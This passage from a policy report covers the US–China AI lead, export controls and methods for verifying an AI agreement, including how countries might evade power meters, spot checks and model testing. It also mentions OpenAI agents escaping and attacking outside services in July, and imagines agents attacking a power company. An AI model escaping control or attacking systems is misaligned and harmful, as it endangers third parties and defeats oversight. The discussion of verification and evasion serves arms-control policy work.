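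Computing power accounts for much of the lead. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50–100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that American developers have access to only about ten times as much. The gap has narrowed because the United States has approved some chip sales to China, failed to stop smuggling, left foreign chip factories open to Chinese front companies, and let Chinese developers rent the best chips abroad. According to the White House, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time of IFP's report, on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

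On November 16, the Commerce Department tightened its rules, including those on renting chips overseas. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence and that China had ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

IFP thinks even tighter controls could raise the advantage in computing power to well over 100 times, which would add "several months" to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models might add about seven months, by an industry estimate. That would extend an eight-month lead to 15 months, so the chip controls would have to add at least nine more to reach IFP's best case of over two years. The controls would also take time to work, since a ban on chipmaking equipment doesn't affect the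 chips China already has.

A two-year lead would roughly cover the extra year or two Amodei wants, but an eight-month lead would not. Neither lead would cover the many years Lifland expects safety work to take. Theft could also end the lead much sooner. IFP thinks AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their model weights.

### What an agreement would have to check

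If the lead is too short, the alternative is an agreement that lets each country check whether the other is complying. Each would have to find out where the other's computing power is, what it is used for, and how fast the resulting models are improving.

| Question | Check | How it works | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the computing power? | Intelligence and chip records | Satellites and heat sensors look for large data centres, and analysts compare them with chip sales | In use for other purposes, but needs expanding |
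| Where is it? | Location reports from chips | Chips securely report roughly where they are | Proposed in a US bill |
| What is it doing? | Power meters | Training and serving customers draw power in different patterns | Promising if nobody cheats |
| What is it doing? | Security features in chips | A chip reports properties of the code it is running | Limited versions exist |
| What is it doing? | Spot checks | An inspector's system re-runs a small sample of jobs and compares the results | Research |
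| What is it doing? | AI inspectors | A trusted AI examines secret records, answers only whether the country complied, and then wipes its memory | Research |
| How fast are models improving? | Shared tests | Both countries test each other's newest models | Tests exist, but secure access for a rival does not |

Power meters are the simplest of the new methods. Large training runs keep thousands of chips working in step, so they produce big, coordinated peaks in power use, while serving customers usually draws less power and more evenly. IFP says early evidence suggests that telling the two apart may be trivial when nobody is hiding anything. A country trying to cheat could disguise one pattern as the other or tamper with the meter. Reinforcement learning may be harder to identify than pretraining because it involves running a model over and over, much as serving customers does.

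Spot checks work like tax audits. If an inspector re-runs a random fraction *s* of all jobs, and a country has hidden *n* forbidden jobs among them, the chance of catching at least one is:

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

Checking 1% of the computing jobs a country declares would have about a 95% chance of catching it if it had disguised 300 of them. But spot checks cover only declared jobs, so they would miss a secret data centre. Every method for checking how a country uses its chips therefore depends on first finding the chips.

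Hidden chips also become more useful over time. IFP thinks training may be getting at least ten times as efficient every year, once better data and later training are included. If a country hid 1.5% of its computing power, as the AI Futures Project assumes it could, then at that rate the hidden chips could do as much about 22 months from now as the country's whole stock can do today. An agreement that limited efficiency research would lengthen that period, but research would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a building full of chips.

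Measuring how fast models improve may be the hardest check. A government could present a weaker model for testing and keep the stronger one secret, or remove a model's safeguards after the inspectors left. Inspectors would therefore need to know that they had seen every advanced model and that nobody had altered one since the test. IFP also doubts that some promises, such as using reinforcement learning only to make models safer, can be verified even in principle.

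### Building the checks early

By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification. IFP thinks that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. Better verification tools would allow narrower agreements that restrict only dangerous research.

IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead jointly with industry. The consortium would decide which facts about computing work governments may need to verify, set dates for having the tools ready, and fund the teams building them. Philanthropists could start it without the government, but IFP wants the government involved because officials know what a treaty would need and because rival companies might not cooperate closely otherwise. A tool designed under American leadership may be less convincing to China,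 but IFP accepts this drawback in order to move quickly.

The consortium would first arrange hardware testbeds, small clusters of modern AI chips that researchers could tamper with and break. A single advanced server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster might cost tens of millions, so few university groups can afford one.

Prizes would come next. In the more ambitious competition, each team would receive a cluster and make mock agreements with the others, for example to run existing models but train no new ones. A team could win money by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. This is a good way to find weak tools quickly, but it would not reproduce everything a state might do, such as blackmailing an employee or planting a flaw in a chip before delivery.

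The last step is to build a fully verifiable data centre, to show that the tools work together on real AI workloads at a reasonable cost. American intelligence agencies would try to get around its checks. IFP would keep it separate from any data centre designed to protect the most valuable model weights, because some verification devices could give spies another way in. An agreement between rivals would face the same conflict, since each country would want to inspect the other's most secret models while protecting its own.

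The fourth proposal, independent monitoring, requires no cooperation from China. American intelligence agencies would use satellite images, intercepted communications, informants and records of chip sales to track where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power and how they use it. This is the method most likely to be ready if a milestone comes early. It can find a large data centre but reveals much less about the work inside.

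American and Chinese developers both use a lot of computing power in third countries, so a treaty between the two governments would miss a training run in Thailand unless Thailand cooperated. An international network of AI testing institutes already has ten members, including the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. IFP wants the network to work on common methods with China, which is not a member.

### What governments promised in autumn 2026

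President Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government published its own account of the results. China's account, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House account, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, except mainly that it calls the technology "super intelligence".

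The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

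Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. Later in the interview, he said the agreement covered only "major" military operations, which is a much weaker promise. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

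| Promise or request | Form | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | Written, by both governments | Any duty to agree on something |
| US–China incident channel | Written, by both governments | Which incidents count, and how soon to report them |
| US–China memorandum on military crisis communication | Written intention to conclude one "as soon as possible" | The memorandum |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Spoken, by Bessent | A text, and a definition of "major" |
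| "Joint guardrails" | Spoken, by Trump | Any content |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Written, by six countries and ten companies | The United States, China, deadlines and common risk limits |
| UN framework for AI risks within a year | Request by the Secretary-General | Agreement from governments |

On November 9, the signatories of the Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).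 Even if they met that deadline, the framework would arrive in November 2027, six months after Kokotajlo expects AI to match the best human AI researchers.

None of these promises limits how fast anyone develops AI, but the incident channel is still worth having. If American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents attacked outside services in July, Chinese officials might well take it for an attack by the US government. A quick, believable explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before such a crisis, because officials who have never used a channel are less likely to trust what they hear through it.

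IFP would use the dialogue for more technical work. The two countries could develop common guidelines for automated AI research and begin discussing which verification tools they would accept, and whether they would inspect each other or leave that to a third party. There is a modest precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that American and Chinese companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could assign this work to the officials.

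### Whether a rival would tolerate the lead

A plan that relies on the American lead also relies on China letting the United States keep it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a rival that believes powerful AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting ability to get its way in every area. If the rival's government expected this to end its country's independence, it might start a war to prevent it. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but a government that feared one might still go to war.

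They propose restraint, in which the United States shows that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. It is hard to make anyone believe this. Their model has two players, the United States and a rival. Only the United States knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It can accept a loss *m* as a sign of good faith. The rival then decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the United States gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive United States gains *V* from using it.

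Money that the United States spends whatever it does later is useless as a signal. An aggressive government ends up with *V* − *m* if it uses the advantage and −*m* if it doesn't, so it still prefers to use it. It would happily pay *m*, wait, and then strike. A cost that falls only on a government that breaks its word works better, because keeping the promise then costs nothing. An aggressive government would keep it if:

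$$m \geq V$$

But *V* could be enormous. A damaged reputation would hardly matter to a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. Intentions can also change, so even a sincere promise from today's president is weak evidence of how a later one would behave with far more power.

So promises are hard to believe in the worst case, where the rival is certain that the United States both will gain the advantage and wants to use it. Patell and Guest find restraint much more promising when the rival has realistic doubts about whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will reach it first, or whether the United States would use it this way.

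The rival's choice then resembles the cost-loss rule. Suppose, for illustration, that war would be a fifth as bad for the rival as losing its independence, and would certainly prevent that loss. The rival would attack if it thought its chance of otherwise losing its independence was above 20%. If it thinks a decisive advantage is 50% likely to be possible, that the United States is 60% likely to get it first, and that an American government with such power is 80% likely to abuse it, the combined chance is 24%. Reducing only the last figure to 50% lowers the combined chance to 15%, so the United States could avert an attack by making abuse seem somewhat less likely, even if the rival still considered it dangerous.

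Several measures could help with this without new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave. Congress could demand a larger role in decisions to use force, and limit how much the Pentagon can hide from it about secret weapons developed with AI. Some of these measures could backfire, since new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons are close.

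Patell and Guest also describe a more drastic option, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke a promise by attacking a rival. That would be a real penalty, but an American government seems very unlikely to accept this arrangement today, and a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back.

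This analysis complicates IFP's plan to extend the lead to over two years. A longer lead gives the United States more time and a stronger position in talks, but it also raises the second of the rival's three probabilities, so the United States has to offer more reassurance as its lead grows.

### Preparing for a visible accident

Governments may not agree to anything serious until an accident frightens them. Some advocates therefore want to draft agreements now, so that leaders can sign them in the weeks when they are willing.

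Nuclear history gives this idea some support. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, countries took five months to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the same subject the year before, so negotiators had earlier work to draw on. The World Health Organization's members, by contrast, took more than five years from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to adopt a pandemic agreement.

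Chernobyl also had advantages that an AI accident might lack. The fallout crossed borders within days, and its source was soon clear. Investigators might take months to establish whether an AI agent, a criminal or a foreign government had caused a cyber-attack, and the company with the best evidence would have strong reasons to play it down. By then, hospitals and banks might depend on the same model, which would make a small repair much more attractive than switching it off.

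People could also draw the wrong lesson. They might blame one careless company and ignore the wider problem. Governments might mainly notice how powerful the technology was, and respond by speeding up their own programmes and making them more secret. Preparation can reduce this risk if officials in both countries agree beforehand on who will investigate, what data companies must preserve, and how the two governments will share early findings. The incident channel would be a natural place to do this.

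The accident may also never come, or may come too late. AI could improve through many small steps, none of them alarming enough to change anyone's mind. A company could fully automate its research without any visible accident. A plan that depends on a disaster would then leave governments waiting through the period when an agreement would do the most good.

Drafting agreements takes so little effort that it is still worthwhile even if they are unlikely to be used, but the drafts should be useful in more than one emergency. Separate texts on reporting incidents, declaring data centres and temporarily limiting training would be easier to adapt than a single treaty written for a particular disaster. The first versions would also have to rely on satellites, chip records and human inspectors for verification, because newer tools may not be ready.

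The drafts need a trigger besides an accident. The two governments could agree to meet within 30 days if their testing bodies found that the speed of AI progress had doubled at two or more companies. Such a finding would frighten far fewer people than an accident would, so leaders would have to promise in advance to attend.
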